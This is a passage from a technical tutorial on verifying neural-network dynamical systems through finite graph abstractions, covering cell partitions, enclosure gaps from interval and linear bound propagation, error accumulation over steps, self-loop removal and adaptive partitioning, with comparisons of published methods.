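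Smaller cells do reduce how far an allowed next state can be from the true one. The successors of a cell span less than Lη + 2δ + 2η in each coordinate. In the x² example, the cell [0.6, 0.8) has three successors, so from x = 0.7 the graph allows any next state between 0.2 and 0.8, although the true one is 0.49. With cells a tenth as wide, the successors would span less than 0.1.

The drawback of smaller cells is a larger graph. Halving η multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ and the number of edges by about the same factor. With ten cells per coordinate in ten dimensions, the graph has 10¹⁰ cells and, if L = 1, about 10¹³ edges.

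No partition can avoid this growth entirely. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer measure the error of an abstraction by the squared distance between a trajectory and the farthest path that the graph allows from the same starting cell, averaged over time and over starting states. They prove that reaching an average error D requires at least a constant times D^(−n/2) cells, for any partition and any fixed trajectory length. Since D is a squared distance, halving the distance multiplies this lower bound by 2ⁿ, the same factor as on a grid. A better partition can still reduce the number of cells by a large constant factor.

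### How the gap shrinks with the cell

The effect of the gap on the number of edges depends on the ratio 2δ/η, and therefore on how fast δ shrinks compared with η.

With interval propagation, δ is proportional to η. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives exact expressions for the box sizes in networks made only of linear layers. For two layers W₁ and W₂ and a cell of half-width η/2, the smallest box around the image has half-widths equal to the row sums of |W₂W₁| times η/2. Interval propagation gives the row sums of |W₂||W₁| times η/2, where the bars take the absolute value of each entry. The interval propagation box is larger whenever terms of opposite sign cancel in W₂W₁, and the ratio between the two sizes doesn't depend on η. A ReLU network is affine within an activation region, so the same calculation applies there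 once the inactive neurons are removed.

On the right half of the tent network, interval propagation adds a width of 2η from the first ReLU to a width of 4η from the second, which gives an interval 6η wide. The true image is only 2η wide, so the gap is 2η on each side. As a result, a cell has 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 successors on average instead of 3, at every cell width.

The computed boxes can be much looser for large networks. Mao and colleagues define tightness τ as the width of the exact box divided by the width of the computed one. They prove that in freshly initialised linear networks, τ falls polynomially with layer width and exponentially with depth. The number of successors per coordinate is L/τ + 1. With L = 1 and τ = 0.01, a cell would have about 101 successors per coordinate, or about 10,000 in two dimensions, and refining the grid doesn't reduce that number.

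**Linear bounds inside one activation region.** If the bounds on the hidden neurons show that each one is always on or always off throughout the cell, CROWN does not approximate any ReLU. The network is then a known affine function on the cell, and CROWN computes its range in each coordinate exactly, so δ = 0. The bounds are tight enough to show this on sufficiently small cells away from the boundaries between regions.

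**Linear bounds across a ReLU kink.** For a neuron whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper linear bound is farthest from the ReLU at zero, where the distance is −lu/(u − l). This is at most (u − l)/4. On small cells u − l is proportional to η, so δ is again proportional to η. For example, on a tent-network cell centred on 1/2, CROWN with slope 0 overshoots the peak by exactly η.

On a fine grid, however, the kinks affect few cells. They form surfaces with one dimension less than the state space, so the share of cells they cross is roughly proportional to η. As η shrinks, the average number of extra successors per cell therefore tends to zero, although the cells on the kinks still have extra successors.

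Over an interval of width w, a smooth activation such as tanh deviates from the straight line between its endpoints by at most Mw²/8, where M is the largest absolute value of its second derivative. Two lines with nearly the right slope can therefore enclose it with a gap proportional to w². The inputs to the neurons vary by amounts proportional to η, so if the verifier uses such lines, δ is proportional to η². The constant of proportionality can be large in a deep network, so this quadratic scaling may begin only at very small η. Jafarpour and colleagues state that the bounds tighten as the box shrinks but do not give a rate.

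| Source of the gap | δ | Extra successors per coordinate as η shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | proportional to η | constant |
| Linear bounds, one activation region | 0 | none |
| Linear bounds, across a ReLU kink | proportional to η | constant, but in a shrinking share of cells |
| Linear bounds, smooth activation | proportional to η² | proportional to η |
| Fixed margin ε | constant | proportional to 1/η |

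The last row concerns the margin that covers the difference between the network and the physical system. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, a cell has 2.2 successors per coordinate at η = 0.1, 4 at η = 0.01 and 22 at η = 0.001. Once cells are narrower than the margin, further refinement makes the graph much larger but adds little precision.

### Loose enclosures and coarse cells

A better verifier can only reduce the part of the successor count that comes from δ. Even with δ = 0, the formula gives L + 1 successors per coordinate. The edges in the x² example are all genuine, and the graph is imprecise because it records which cell a state is in but not where in the cell it lies.

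Coarse cells can make a proof fail even when the verifier is exact. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) describes a two-dimensional system that has a safe control strategy. When the system is divided into cells of width 1, some cells contain a state that moves into an unsafe cell, so the whole cell counts as unsafe. This makes more cells unsafe, until no safe cells are left. Real states make these transitions, so no verifier could remove them.

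Simulating states from the troublesome cell can show whether the problem is the cell itself or a loose verifier. If the simulated states reach all the listed successors, only smaller or differently shaped cells will help. If they reach few of them, a tighter verifier is worth trying before dividing the cell, because dividing it requires many more verifier calls, and interval propagation would still produce extra edges for the smaller cells.

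### A comparison on three systems

Peper and colleagues measured these effects on three systems, none of which has a learned dynamics model. The first is a synthetic linear map that spirals into a fixed point. The second is mountain car, a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which a car with a weak engine must get up a hill. A neural network controls the car, but the car's equations of motion are known. The third is a unicycle, a vehicle that moves at constant speed and uses a hand-written steering rule to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. The grids had 100 × 100 cells for the first two systems and 60 × 60 × 60 for the unicycle.

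They built each graph in three ways: from a box around the image of each cell, from a polytope (a region with flat faces, which need not align with the axes), and from randomly sampled transitions. The last column gives the share of safe cells that the model checker could verify. A cell counts as safe if a separate, denser analysis found that it meets the system's whole specification.

| System | Method | Mean successors | Maximum | Build time (s) | Safe cells verified |
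|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Box | 4.07 | 9 | 0.138 | 0.931 |
| Synthetic | Polytope | 3.64 | 5 | 1.028 | 0.941 |
| Synthetic | Sampling | 3.27 | 4 | 0.782 | 0.942 |
| Mountain car | Box | 4.64 | 80 | 0.179 | 0.836 |
| Mountain car | Polytope | 4.37 | 51 | 2.514 | 0.891 |
| Mountain car | Sampling | 3.77 | 10 | 2.199 | 0.900 |
| Unicycle | Box | 9.62 | 54 | 9.130 | 0.217 |
| Unicycle | Polytope | 8.72 | 46 | 161.906 | 0.220 |
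| Unicycle | Sampling | 6.68 | 22 | 43.430 | 0.271 |

The means for boxes are close to the formula. In the synthetic system, each coordinate of the next state is 0.8 times one coordinate plus or minus 0.3 times the other, so L = 1.1 and the formula gives 2.1² = 4.41. The reported mean of 4.07 is lower, probably because the map sends about 8% of the domain off the grid, where there are no cells to count. For the unicycle, L = 1 would give 8, but each cell contains a range of headings, which spreads out the next positions and raises the prediction to about 9.9 if one ignores steering.

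The same tutorial also confirms that refinement helps even when it doesn't reduce the number of successors per cell. For mountain car, the box method gave a mean of 4.26 successors per cell on a 20 × 20 grid, slightly fewer than on the 100 × 100 grid, but the model checker verified only 8% of the safe cells, compared with 84% on the finer grid. For the unicycle, going from 20 to 60 cells per coordinate raised the mean number of successors from 8.90 to 9.62 and the share of safe cells verified from 9% to 22%.

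A few cells are much less precise than the average. The worst mountain-car cell has 80 successors with boxes, while no cell has more than 10 with sampling. Peper and colleagues attribute such differences to nonlinear dynamics that distort the images. The wall at the left end of the track probably contributes, since the simulator sets the car's speed to zero there. If some states in a cell hit the wall and others just miss it, the image has two separate pieces, and a box around them also includes the space between them.

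Polytopes took 7 to 18 times as long to build as boxes, and they improved precision clearly on mountain car but hardly at all on the unicycle. The soundness of their graphs is also doubtful for these two systems. Peper and colleagues say that the polytope method meets the soundness condition, but their formula combines 2ⁿ points, evidently the images of the cell's corners, and makes no allowance for curvature. The result is exact for the linear system, but a nonlinear map can send interior states outside the polytope, as the tent network does on cell B. For the unicycle, the curvature of the heading term alone would push states out by less than 1% of a cell width, but that is enough to make the graph miss an edge. The error could be larger on mountain car, because the controller chooses among three throttle settings and may choose a different one in the middle of a cell than at its corners.

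Sampling has the best figures in the last column, but its guarantee is only statistical. Here the certificate establishes with 99% confidence that the total probability of the missed transitions is below 1%. A graph on the 100 × 100 grid could still lack every edge from almost 100 cells and meet that bound.

On the synthetic system, sampling missed about 10% of the real edges. It found 3.27 successors per cell, while the polytopes, which are exact for this system, give 3.64. Each cell received about 144 samples, so an edge taken by 0.1% of a cell's states had a 13% chance of being found. The verified share does not show these losses, because it counts only safe cells and would not fall if a missing edge led the model checker to approve an unsafe one.

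## Why do errors accumulate over many steps?

A graph with no spurious transitions can still contain spurious paths. In the tent graph, both edges of the path C, C, A are genuine, but the path is spurious. Only the state 2/3 takes the first edge and only states above 5/6 take the second, so a state on this path would have to jump from one place in C to another. The graph still contains the path because it doesn't record where a state is within a cell.

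The tent graph has 12 paths of three cells, and only C, C, A and C, C, B are spurious. This is unusually few because every edge except the self-loop on C leads to a cell that the source cell's image covers completely. Every state in the target cell therefore has a predecessor in the source cell, so one can construct a trajectory for a path made of these edges by working backward from its last cell. On an ordinary grid, many images cover only part of a cell they meet, but the graph still lets the next step start from the uncovered part.

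For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.3 on [0, 100) moves every state 0.3 to the right. If the cells are [0, 1), [1, 2) and so on, each cell has a self-loop and an edge to the next cell, and both correspond to real transitions. In ten steps the network moves every state by 3, but the graph contains a ten-step path that never leaves the first cell and another that advances ten cells.

### How fast the error grows

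To bound the error, take a trajectory x(0), x(1), … and any path of cells q(0), q(1), … whose first cell contains x(0). Let d(k) be the greatest distance between x(k) and any point of q(k), where distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the network can multiply the distance between two states.

1. Every point of q(k) lies within d(k) of x(k), so the network maps it to a point within L·d(k) of x(k+1).
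2. The graph has an edge to q(k+1) only if that cell meets the enclosure of f(q(k)). Some point of q(k+1) therefore lies within δ of the image, and within L·d(k) + δ of x(k+1).
3. The cell is η wide, so its other points are at most η farther away.

Together these give

d(k+1) ≤ L·d(k) + η + δ.

Since x(0) lies in q(0), d(0) is at most η. Applying the inequality k times gives

d(k) ≤ Lᵏ·η + (η + δ)·(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1),

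or (k + 1)η + kδ if L = 1. The term Lᵏ·η bounds how far two trajectories from the same cell can really separate. The rest is error that the abstraction adds. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, the values after 20 steps are:

| L | Separation of real trajectories, at most | Bound on d(20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 1.1 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

If the network brings states closer together, the error stays bounded over any horizon. For L = 0.9, it never exceeds (η + δ)/(1 − L) = 0.15. For L = 1.1, doubling the horizon to 40 steps raises the bound from 0.93 to 7.1. The bound is proportional to η and δ together, so offsetting this increase would require cells about 7.7 times narrower, or about 450 times as many cells in three dimensions. The tent network has L = 2, and with cells of width 0.01 and exact images, its bound exceeds the width of the whole domain after six steps.

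The true error can be smaller than the bound. For the network that moves states by 0.3, the bound after ten steps is 11, but the farthest point the graph allows is 8 from the trajectory.

### The wrapping effect

Reachability tools often propagate a single box that contains all the states of interest, and put a new box around the result after every step. The error can then grow much faster than in a graph. Suppose a network rotates the plane by 45° about the centre of a square. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest box around it is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates this larger box, so the new box is wider by another factor of √2. After eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the original square and has 256 times its area, although the true set has made a full turn back to its original position. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

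A partition weakens the effect because the graph wraps each small cell separately instead of the whole set. If the square has width 1 and the cells have width 0.01, the cells reached after eight steps extend at most about 0.15 beyond the true set. This follows from a bound like the one above, using straight-line distance because rotation preserves it. The error now grows by a fixed amount per step instead of by a factor of √2.

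Wrapping also happens inside a single step if a verifier puts a new box around the set after every layer. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) reduces this wrapping for invertible networks, which map the boundary of a set onto the boundary of its image, so the verifier only has to propagate the boundary. In a two-dimensional example, the method needed 400 small pieces of boundary instead of 10,000 small boxes. It doesn't apply to the tent network, which isn't invertible because it maps both ends of B to 2/3 and its middle to 1. The paper's test for invertibility also requires smooth activation functions.

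Another remedy is to rotate the boxes. *ReachLipBnB* (2022) aligns each new box with the principal components of simulated trajectories, the directions in which the simulated states vary most. The simulations determine only the orientation, so the box remains sound even if they are unrepresentative.

Another option is to avoid enclosing the whole set in a box between steps. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes each set by an expression c + Az plus a small box, where z is the initial state. For the rotation, each step multiplies the matrix A by the rotation matrix and the small box stays empty, so there is no wrapping. For a neural network, CROWN supplies the linear part and the small box covers the nonlinear remainder, so some error still accumulates. Shen and Chou ran the method on graphics processors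 for systems of up to 72 dimensions, and trained dynamics models and controllers with a penalty on large reachable sets. The size of the expression grows with the square of the dimension, whereas the number of cells in a partition grows exponentially.

### Bounding several steps at once

Two copies of the network, one after the other, form a deeper network that computes f(f(x)). A verifier can bound k such copies in one pass without putting a box around the intermediate states. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) calls this one-shot analysis. It calls the usual method, which starts each step from the previous box, recursive.

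They prove that one-shot bounds are never looser than recursive bounds for a large class of verifiers. A one-shot analysis requires the state after the first step to satisfy the constraints that describe the first copy of the network, whereas a recursive analysis lets it be anywhere in the box that bounds it. Every solution of the one-shot problem is therefore also a solution of the recursive one, so the recursive bound is at least as loose. The argument works if the constraints for different layers share no auxiliary variables, which is true of complete verifiers, linear programming and backward bound propagation as in CROWN. It also assumes that both analyses use the same lines to enclose each neuron. CROWN usually chooses slopes from the bounds on each neuron, so occasional exceptions seem possible in practice.

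The result does not hold for every method. Chen and colleagues trained a ReLU network on a two-dimensional oscillator and bounded it with forward propagation, which computes linear bounds from input to output. After only two steps, one-shot analysis gave looser boxes than recursive analysis.

Their main experiment used a neural dynamics model of a cart that balances a pole, together with its controller. The network had four inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and four outputs, and each step covered 0.05 seconds. With linear programming, the recursive boxes were already very loose within 8 steps, while one-shot analysis gave informative bounds for 30. The price was time: 161.3 seconds for 8 steps, against 3.1 seconds. If every cell of a 1,000-cell partition took as long, the computation would need about 45 hours instead of 52 minutes. (Small cells would probably take less time than the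 fairly large initial set in this experiment, because fewer neurons are unstable on them.)

Backward bound propagation was much faster but less useful over several steps. On a different model of the same cart, with a separate neural controller and bounded disturbances, three steps took 2.22 seconds in one pass and 1.01 seconds recursively. The one-pass boxes were tighter, but after the third step the boxes from both methods were too loose to be informative. Chen and colleagues found that the gap between the two methods narrowed when they bounded the oscillator's states with eight lines instead of a box's four sides.

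Computing the exact set avoids the error. Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, did this for a learned pendulum model in 87 seconds on a laptop for 50 steps. That is fast for exact sets, but a pendulum has only two state variables. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the size of the exact sets grows with the number of unstable ReLUs over all steps. For larger problems, the method therefore treats a chosen number of these ReLUs exactly and relaxes those expected to matter least. If the chosen number covers all the unstable ReLUs, the result is exact.

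### Deciding when to use a long query

One can also mix the two kinds of analysis, for example by analysing five steps in one query, putting a box around the result, and continuing from there. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, automate the choice of how many steps each query should cover. The user gives a time budget. The algorithm starts from the initial set each time and bounds one step, then two, then three, until it estimates that a longer query would put the whole computation over budget. It then covers the rest of the horizon in jumps of roughly the length it has reached. Because this order keeps the early sets tight, there is less error to multiply later.

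The tests of the algorithm used a pendulum, an oscillator and two versions of a car. All had known equations of motion and a neural controller, so the times may differ for learned dynamics. The car tests compared the algorithm with one-step boxes and with an earlier scheme in which people chose the length of each query by hand. Error here means the total volume of the boxes divided by the total volume of the smallest boxes around a million simulated trajectories, so 1 is ideal.

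| Method | Car 1: error | Car 1: time (s) | Car 2: error | Car 2: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 37.7 | 10.3 | 37.9 | 11.1 |
| Lengths chosen by hand | 4.90 | 400 | 5.29 | 378 |
| TTT | 3.89 | 117 | 4.43 | 131 |

Across all the problems, TTT reached about the same error as the hand-chosen scheme in 20–70% less time. Comparing volumes somewhat exaggerates TTT's advantage over one-step boxes, because errors in several coordinates multiply. For the first car, the one-step boxes were 1.88 times too wide and TTT's were 1.28 times too wide.

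TTT is a heuristic, and a larger budget doesn't always give tighter sets. It estimates that query time grows linearly with the number of steps, but in the worst case the growth is exponential. Later methods still involve a choice between long and short queries. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) lets the user set the number of steps per query, from one to the full horizon. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) names scalability as the main difficulty of long queries, and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes both kinds of query and the loose sets that repeated box approximations can cause.

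### Edges that span several steps

A tight bound on k steps helps a model checker only if it is built into the graph. The simplest way to do this is to have each edge represent k applications of the network. With five-step edges, a path of 20 steps contains 4 edges instead of 20, so the position within a cell is lost fewer times. If δ stayed at 0.005, the bounds in the earlier table would fall from 0.13, 0.31 and 0.93 to about 0.03, 0.07 and 0.21. In practice δ will usually be larger, since the verifier must bound a network five times as deep. For the network that moves states by 0.3, ten-step edges remove the error, because ten steps map each cell exactly onto the cell three places to its right.

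Longer edges also increase the number of successors, because five steps stretch the image by L⁵ instead of L. With exact enclosures, the average number of successors per coordinate is L + 1 for one step and L⁵ + 1 for five. It rises from 2.1 to 2.6 for L = 1.1, but from 3 to 33 for L = 2.

A trajectory could pass through an obstacle at the third step and be clear of it at the fifth, so one has to enclose the state at every intermediate step and treat the edge as unsafe if any of these enclosures touches an obstacle or leaves the domain. A visit to the goal at an intermediate step counts only if the whole enclosure at that step lies in the goal. The operator ○ now refers to a time five steps later, so a formula that uses it has to be rewritten.

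### States that record past cells

A graph can keep one-step edges and still exclude impossible paths if its nodes record the last few cells instead of only the current one. With a memory of two cells, the nodes are pairs such as (C, C), and there is an edge from (p, q) to (q, r) if some trajectory visits p, q and r in consecutive steps. A verifier checks whether any x in p has f(x) in q and f(f(x)) in r. As with ordinary edges, the edge must be included if the verifier can't decide.

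On the tent network, the query for C, C, A is unsatisfiable even with closed boxes, because the only possible starting point is 2/3 and its trajectory never reaches A. The query for C, C, B is satisfiable with closed boxes because 2/3 is also the upper end of B, so removing that edge requires the half-open convention. The node (C, C) is then its own only successor. A model checker can now prove that a trajectory that spends two consecutive steps in C stays there forever, which was impossible on the original graph. The new graph has no finite spurious paths.

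Control theorists call such a construction an l-complete approximation. It allows a sequence of cells if every run of l + 1 consecutive cells in it occurs in a real trajectory. The ordinary exact graph is the case l = 1, and the pairs above are the case l = 2. *Constructing (Bi)Similar Finite State Abstractions using Asynchronous l-Complete Approximations* (2014) defines the strongest l-complete approximation as the one that contains all real behaviour and is contained in every other l-complete approximation. At the start of a trajectory there are not yet l cells to record, so *Asynchronous l-Complete Approximations* (2014) also includes shorter records. In its example with two symbols, a and b, the nodes for l = 2 are the empty record, a, b, aa, ab and ba, but not bb, because the system never produces b twice in a row.

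Longer records require more nodes. For the tent network, records of one to five cells require 3, 6, 10, 17 and 28 nodes. With 1,000 cells and four genuine successors each, records of three cells could require 16,000. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer cite a proof that the number grows exponentially with the length of the record for chaotic deterministic systems, which are also the systems where errors grow fastest. It therefore makes sense to use longer records only where they help. *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric* (2024) does this, but it builds the records from samples, and its proof that they contain all behaviour assumes that sampling finds every sequence that can occur. The earlier *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems* (2022) states that its finite-memory model remains an approximation whatever the length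 of the record.

Noise makes memory harder to use. In a deterministic system, short sequences can be joined wherever they overlap. *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (2025) explains that this rule fails for stochastic systems and develops different mathematics for them.

### Self-loops and "eventually" properties

Self-loops are the most troublesome source of spurious paths. If a cell has a self-loop, some path repeats it forever, so a model checker cannot prove that every path from that cell eventually reaches a goal elsewhere. This happens even when the self-loop is genuine. In the network that moves states by 0.3, every cell has a genuine self-loop, but no trajectory stays in a cell for long.

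Peper and colleagues delete a self-loop if they can prove that every trajectory leaves the cell within K steps. They start with R(0) = q and compute

R(k+1) = R(k) ∩ box(f(R(k))),

where box means the smallest box around the set, or in practice any enclosing box. If a trajectory has stayed in q for k steps, its current state lies in R(k). Once R(k) is empty, no trajectory can have stayed that long. For the cell [0, 1) in the example, the sets are [0.3, 1), [0.6, 1), [0.9, 1) and then the empty set, so every trajectory leaves within four steps. For cell C of the tent network, R(1) contains only the point 2/3, and so does every later set. The test correctly keeps the loop, because 2/3 never leaves.

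They also give a statistical version, which simulates 469 trajectories from the cell for up to 50 steps. If all of them leave, it follows with 99% confidence that at least 99% of trajectories do, and they delete the loop. This isn't a proof for every state. On cell C, practically every sample would leave after one step, and the test would delete the loop that 2/3 takes forever. (Yang and colleagues, who also removed loops on the basis of samples, ran the same kind of risk.)

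The table shows what the reachability test achieved on two of the three systems from the earlier comparison.

| System | Method | Cells with self-loops, before → after | Safe cells verified, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Box | 3.7% → 0.4% | 0.836 → 0.895 |
| Mountain car | Polytope | 3.3% → 0.4% | 0.891 → 0.898 |
| Mountain car | Sampling | 2.2% → 0.1% | 0.900 → 0.933 |
| Unicycle | Box | 1.1% → 0.0% | 0.192 → 0.196 |
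| Unicycle | Polytope | 0.5% → 0.0% | 0.195 → 0.401 |
| Unicycle | Sampling | 0.1% → 0.0% | 0.240 → 0.630 |

Only about one cell in 200 had a loop in the unicycle's polytope graph, but deleting the loops raised the share of safe cells that the model checker could verify from 0.195 to 0.401. One loop is enough to prevent verification of every cell with a path through it. The unicycle's box graph hardly improved, although it also lost nearly all its loops. Its remaining surplus edges probably form longer cycles or lead into the obstacle. On the third system, the linear map that spirals into a fixed point, deleting loops changed nothing. Peper and colleagues suggest that most of its loops lie near the fixed point, which is inside the goal, where loops don't affect verification.

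These figures are somewhat uncertain because the sampled graphs and the unicycle's polytope graph may lack genuine edges. The "before" values for the unicycle are also a little lower than in the main comparison, although the grid was the same size. Building the unicycle's polytope graph took 826 seconds with the test and 162 seconds without it.

If we delete a genuine self-loop, the graph no longer follows trajectories step by step. A trajectory that spends three steps in q before it moves to q′ now corresponds to the path q, q′. This doesn't affect LTL formulas without ○, such as □¬U, ◇G and ¬U 𝒰 G, because they don't depend on how many times a cell repeats before the state moves on. Formulas with ○, and any property that counts steps, can give wrong results. In the example, the graph without loops appears to prove that a trajectory from the first cell reaches [5, 6) in five steps, when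 it takes 14 to 17. The restriction matters in practice because Peper and colleagues' rules for translating formulas to the graph also cover ○.

A safer way to use the same proof is to keep the loop and have the model checker ignore paths that stay in q forever. Every trajectory of the network still has a corresponding path, so the result is sound for all LTL formulas, including those with ○. This also works for longer cycles, where there may be no single edge to delete. If the test shows that every trajectory leaves a group of cells within K steps, the model checker can ignore all paths that stay in the group forever. If the test can't show this for a cycle, its cells need to be divided into smaller ones, and a spurious counterexample can show where.

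## How should the state space be divided?

A uniform grid must use the smallest cell width needed anywhere in the state space. Suppose a proof needs cells of width 0.01 in 5% of a three-dimensional unit cube, while width 0.05 is enough elsewhere. A uniform grid then has a million cells. If we start with the 8,000 cells of width 0.05 and divide only 400 of them into 125 each, the total is 57,600.

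Uneven partitions have drawbacks, though. Dividing the ends of a box by η no longer gives its successors, so the program has to search for them. A large cell next to small ones has many successors. If the image of a cell of width 0.05 is as wide as the cell, the image meets six of the small cells per coordinate on average, or 216 in three dimensions. A path also loses its precision whenever it enters a large cell, because the η in the bound on d(k+1) is the width of the cell it enters.

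### Which cells to split

A spurious counterexample can show where to divide a cell. For example, cutting cell C of the tent network at 5/6 removes the spurious path C, C, A, because 2/3 and the states that move to A then lie in different cells. The path C, C, B survives because states just above 2/3 move to B, and only a cell containing just the state 2/3 would remove it. Recording past cells removes both paths, so smaller cells aren't always the best remedy.

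A model checker usually leaves many cells undecided, and following up one counterexample for each would be slow. Reed and colleagues split the undecided cells that have an edge to a "yes" or a "no" cell, so the refinement works outward from what is already settled. For their robot with laser readings, the first abstraction took 681 seconds and ten rounds of refinement took two hours. Model checking took less than a second per round, and nearly all the rest went into bounding the images of cells, so a poor choice of cells to split is expensive. (For noisy models, Adams and colleagues rank cells by a score.)

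One can also split the cells with the largest enclosure gap δ. For example, if one cuts cell B of the tent network at 1/2, no ReLU switches inside either half and CROWN's enclosures become exact. One can estimate δ without knowing the image by comparing the enclosure with the smallest box around some simulated next states. This overestimates δ, since the simulated states don't fill the image. Cutting wherever a ReLU switches eventually turns the activation regions into cells.

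Another criterion is how much the network stretches a cell. This can give a different ranking from the gap. The tent network stretches by a factor of 2 on both sides of the peak, so all cells rank equally by stretching, but B ranks first by the gap.

Splitting a cell requires new enclosures only for its parts. The cells that lead to it keep their old enclosures, which the program compares with the new parts.

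### Which side to cut

Halving every side of an n-dimensional cell produces 2ⁿ cells, while halving one side produces two. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side, but which side is longest depends on the units, since a position range is numerically a thousand times longer in metres than in kilometres. This rule also ignores the network. For example, if a neuron computes 10x + y on a cell 1 wide in x and 2 wide in y, its value varies by 12. Cutting y, the longer side, reduces this to 11, but cutting x reduces it to 7. For a single neuron, the best side to cut is the one with the largest product of width and absolute weight. For a whole network, one can try all n cuts by computing 2n enclosures, which a verifier can do in one batch.

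Choosing cuts selectively can greatly reduce run time. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) tests ReachLP, an earlier tool that divides the initial set into boxes, with uniform cuts and with cuts guided by simulation. On a system with two state variables, the uniform version took 6.0 seconds and the guided version took 1.1 seconds. On a quadrotor model with six state variables, the guided version took 18.8 seconds and the uniform version had not finished after 27 hours. The paper gives no figures for the precision of the two versions.

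### Cells that follow the data

Yang and colleagues choose cells by how many sampled states they contain. They simulate the network from random starting states and count the samples. If N_i of the N samples lie in cell i, its share is p_i = N_i/N, and the Shannon entropy of the partition is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

For a given number of cells, H is largest when they all contain equally many samples. If a cut divides the samples of cell i into groups of N₁ and N₂, the entropy rises by

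ΔH = (N₁ log₂(N_i/N₁) + N₂ log₂(N_i/N₂)) / N.

An even cut therefore adds p_i bits to H, where p_i is the cell's share of all samples. The published formula divides by N_i instead of N, which doesn't follow from the definition of H. With N_i, every even cut would add one bit, however few samples the cell contained.

The method, called maximum-entropy partitioning, works as follows:

1. Start with the working zone, the box spanned by the smallest and largest values in the data, as a single cell.
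2. Take the cell with the longest side and cut that side in half. Stop if the side is already shorter than a chosen minimum.
3. If ΔH reaches a chosen threshold, keep the two halves. Otherwise undo the cut and set the cell aside for good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the cells that are left.
5. Compute the edges from one enclosure per cell.
6. Delete the self-loops that the sampled trajectories suggest are harmless.

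Step 3 can stop dividing a cell too early. If all the samples in the cell lie in one half, the cut adds no entropy and the method sets the cell aside, even if further cuts would have separated the samples.

The handwriting models come from the LASA data set of 30 hand-drawn shapes. Yang and colleagues modelled two of them, an angle and the letter P. Each model had 20 ReLU neurons with random, fixed input weights, so training adjusted only the output layer. Using 20 simulated trajectories and a threshold of apparently 0.04, they obtained 28 cells for the angle and 27 for the P. These counts are plausible if the program divided by N, because a series of even cuts would then stop once a cell held less than 4% of the samples.

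Two of the properties that Yang and colleagues report as true require only that a path exists, to cell 12 in the angle graph and from cell 4 to cell 16 in the P graph. The property that could carry over to the network is that every edge from the starting cell of the angle graph leads to cell 25, but this depends on step 6. There, they assume that if a cell contains no invariant set (a set that trajectories never leave), then no trajectory has more than 100 states in it. They then delete a cell's self-loop if no sampled trajectory has more than 100 states there. This relies on the converse of their assumption, and a cell that the samples leave quickly could still contain an invariant set. Twenty trajectories may also miss the states that stay longer. Even if every trajectory eventually leaves, deleting a genuine self-loop can make a statement about the next step, such as this one, true of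 the graph but false of the network. The method also has no "outside" node, so it omits transitions that leave the working zone.

The cells follow the density of the data, which is largely unrelated to where the graph is imprecise. Simulated states cluster where trajectories move slowly, such as near a resting point, so the smallest cells are there. The tent network is an extreme case. With a threshold of 0.04, states drawn uniformly from [0, 1] would give 32 equal cells, but simulated runs of 400 steps would give only six, with the two smallest next to 0, because in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic every run reaches 0 after about 53 steps and stays there. Neither partition takes into account the ReLU that switches at 1/2. Following the data makes some sense for a learned model, since its predictions deserve little trust where there are no data, but Yang and colleagues don't compare their partition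 with a uniform grid of the same size.

In a later paper, *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems*, Yang, Mo and Xiang (2024) change the model as well as the abstraction. They first divide the state space by maximum entropy and train a separate 20-neuron network on each part. They then merge parts whose data a single small network can fit with low error, which reduced one handwriting model from 37 parts to 12. For the abstraction, they compute a new partition from 400 simulated trajectories of 400 steps, which gave 11 cells for the same model. A cell can overlap several parts, so they intersect it with each part, bound the output of that part's network on the intersection, and take the union of the bounds.

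On the four shapes in the paper's tables, the small networks trained 21 to 49 times faster than a single network with 200 neurons, but their mean error was 3.8 to 5.2 times as high. The paper does not describe deleting self-loops, so the most serious objection to the earlier method does not apply here. Its three example results still prove nothing about the model, because two show only that a suitable path exists in the graph, and the third shows only that a property of all next steps fails on the graph.

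### Splitting where boxes grow

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, split boxes according to how fast they grow. They study continuous-time systems with a neural controller that updates its output at fixed intervals. The algorithm follows a box for a fraction of one interval, measures its growth and predicts its width at the end. For example, if a box grows by 10% in the first tenth of the interval and keeps growing exponentially, it ends up 2.6 times as wide. If the predicted width exceeds a tolerance, the algorithm returns to the start of the interval and splits the box. Each coordinate has its own tolerance, which avoids the problem with units.

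They prove that the growth of the boxes has three sources: the expansion of the system, the initial width of the box and the error of the network verifier. For one step of a neural dynamics model, these correspond to L, η and δ in the enclosure width Lη + 2δ. A smaller box always reduces η's contribution, but reducing the verifier's error requires computing new bounds on the network, which takes longer. The algorithm therefore recomputes the bounds only down to a chosen depth of splitting. Below that depth, smaller boxes reuse the linear bounds of the larger box that contains them. Jafarpour and colleagues had shown that these bounds remain valid on any part of the larger box.

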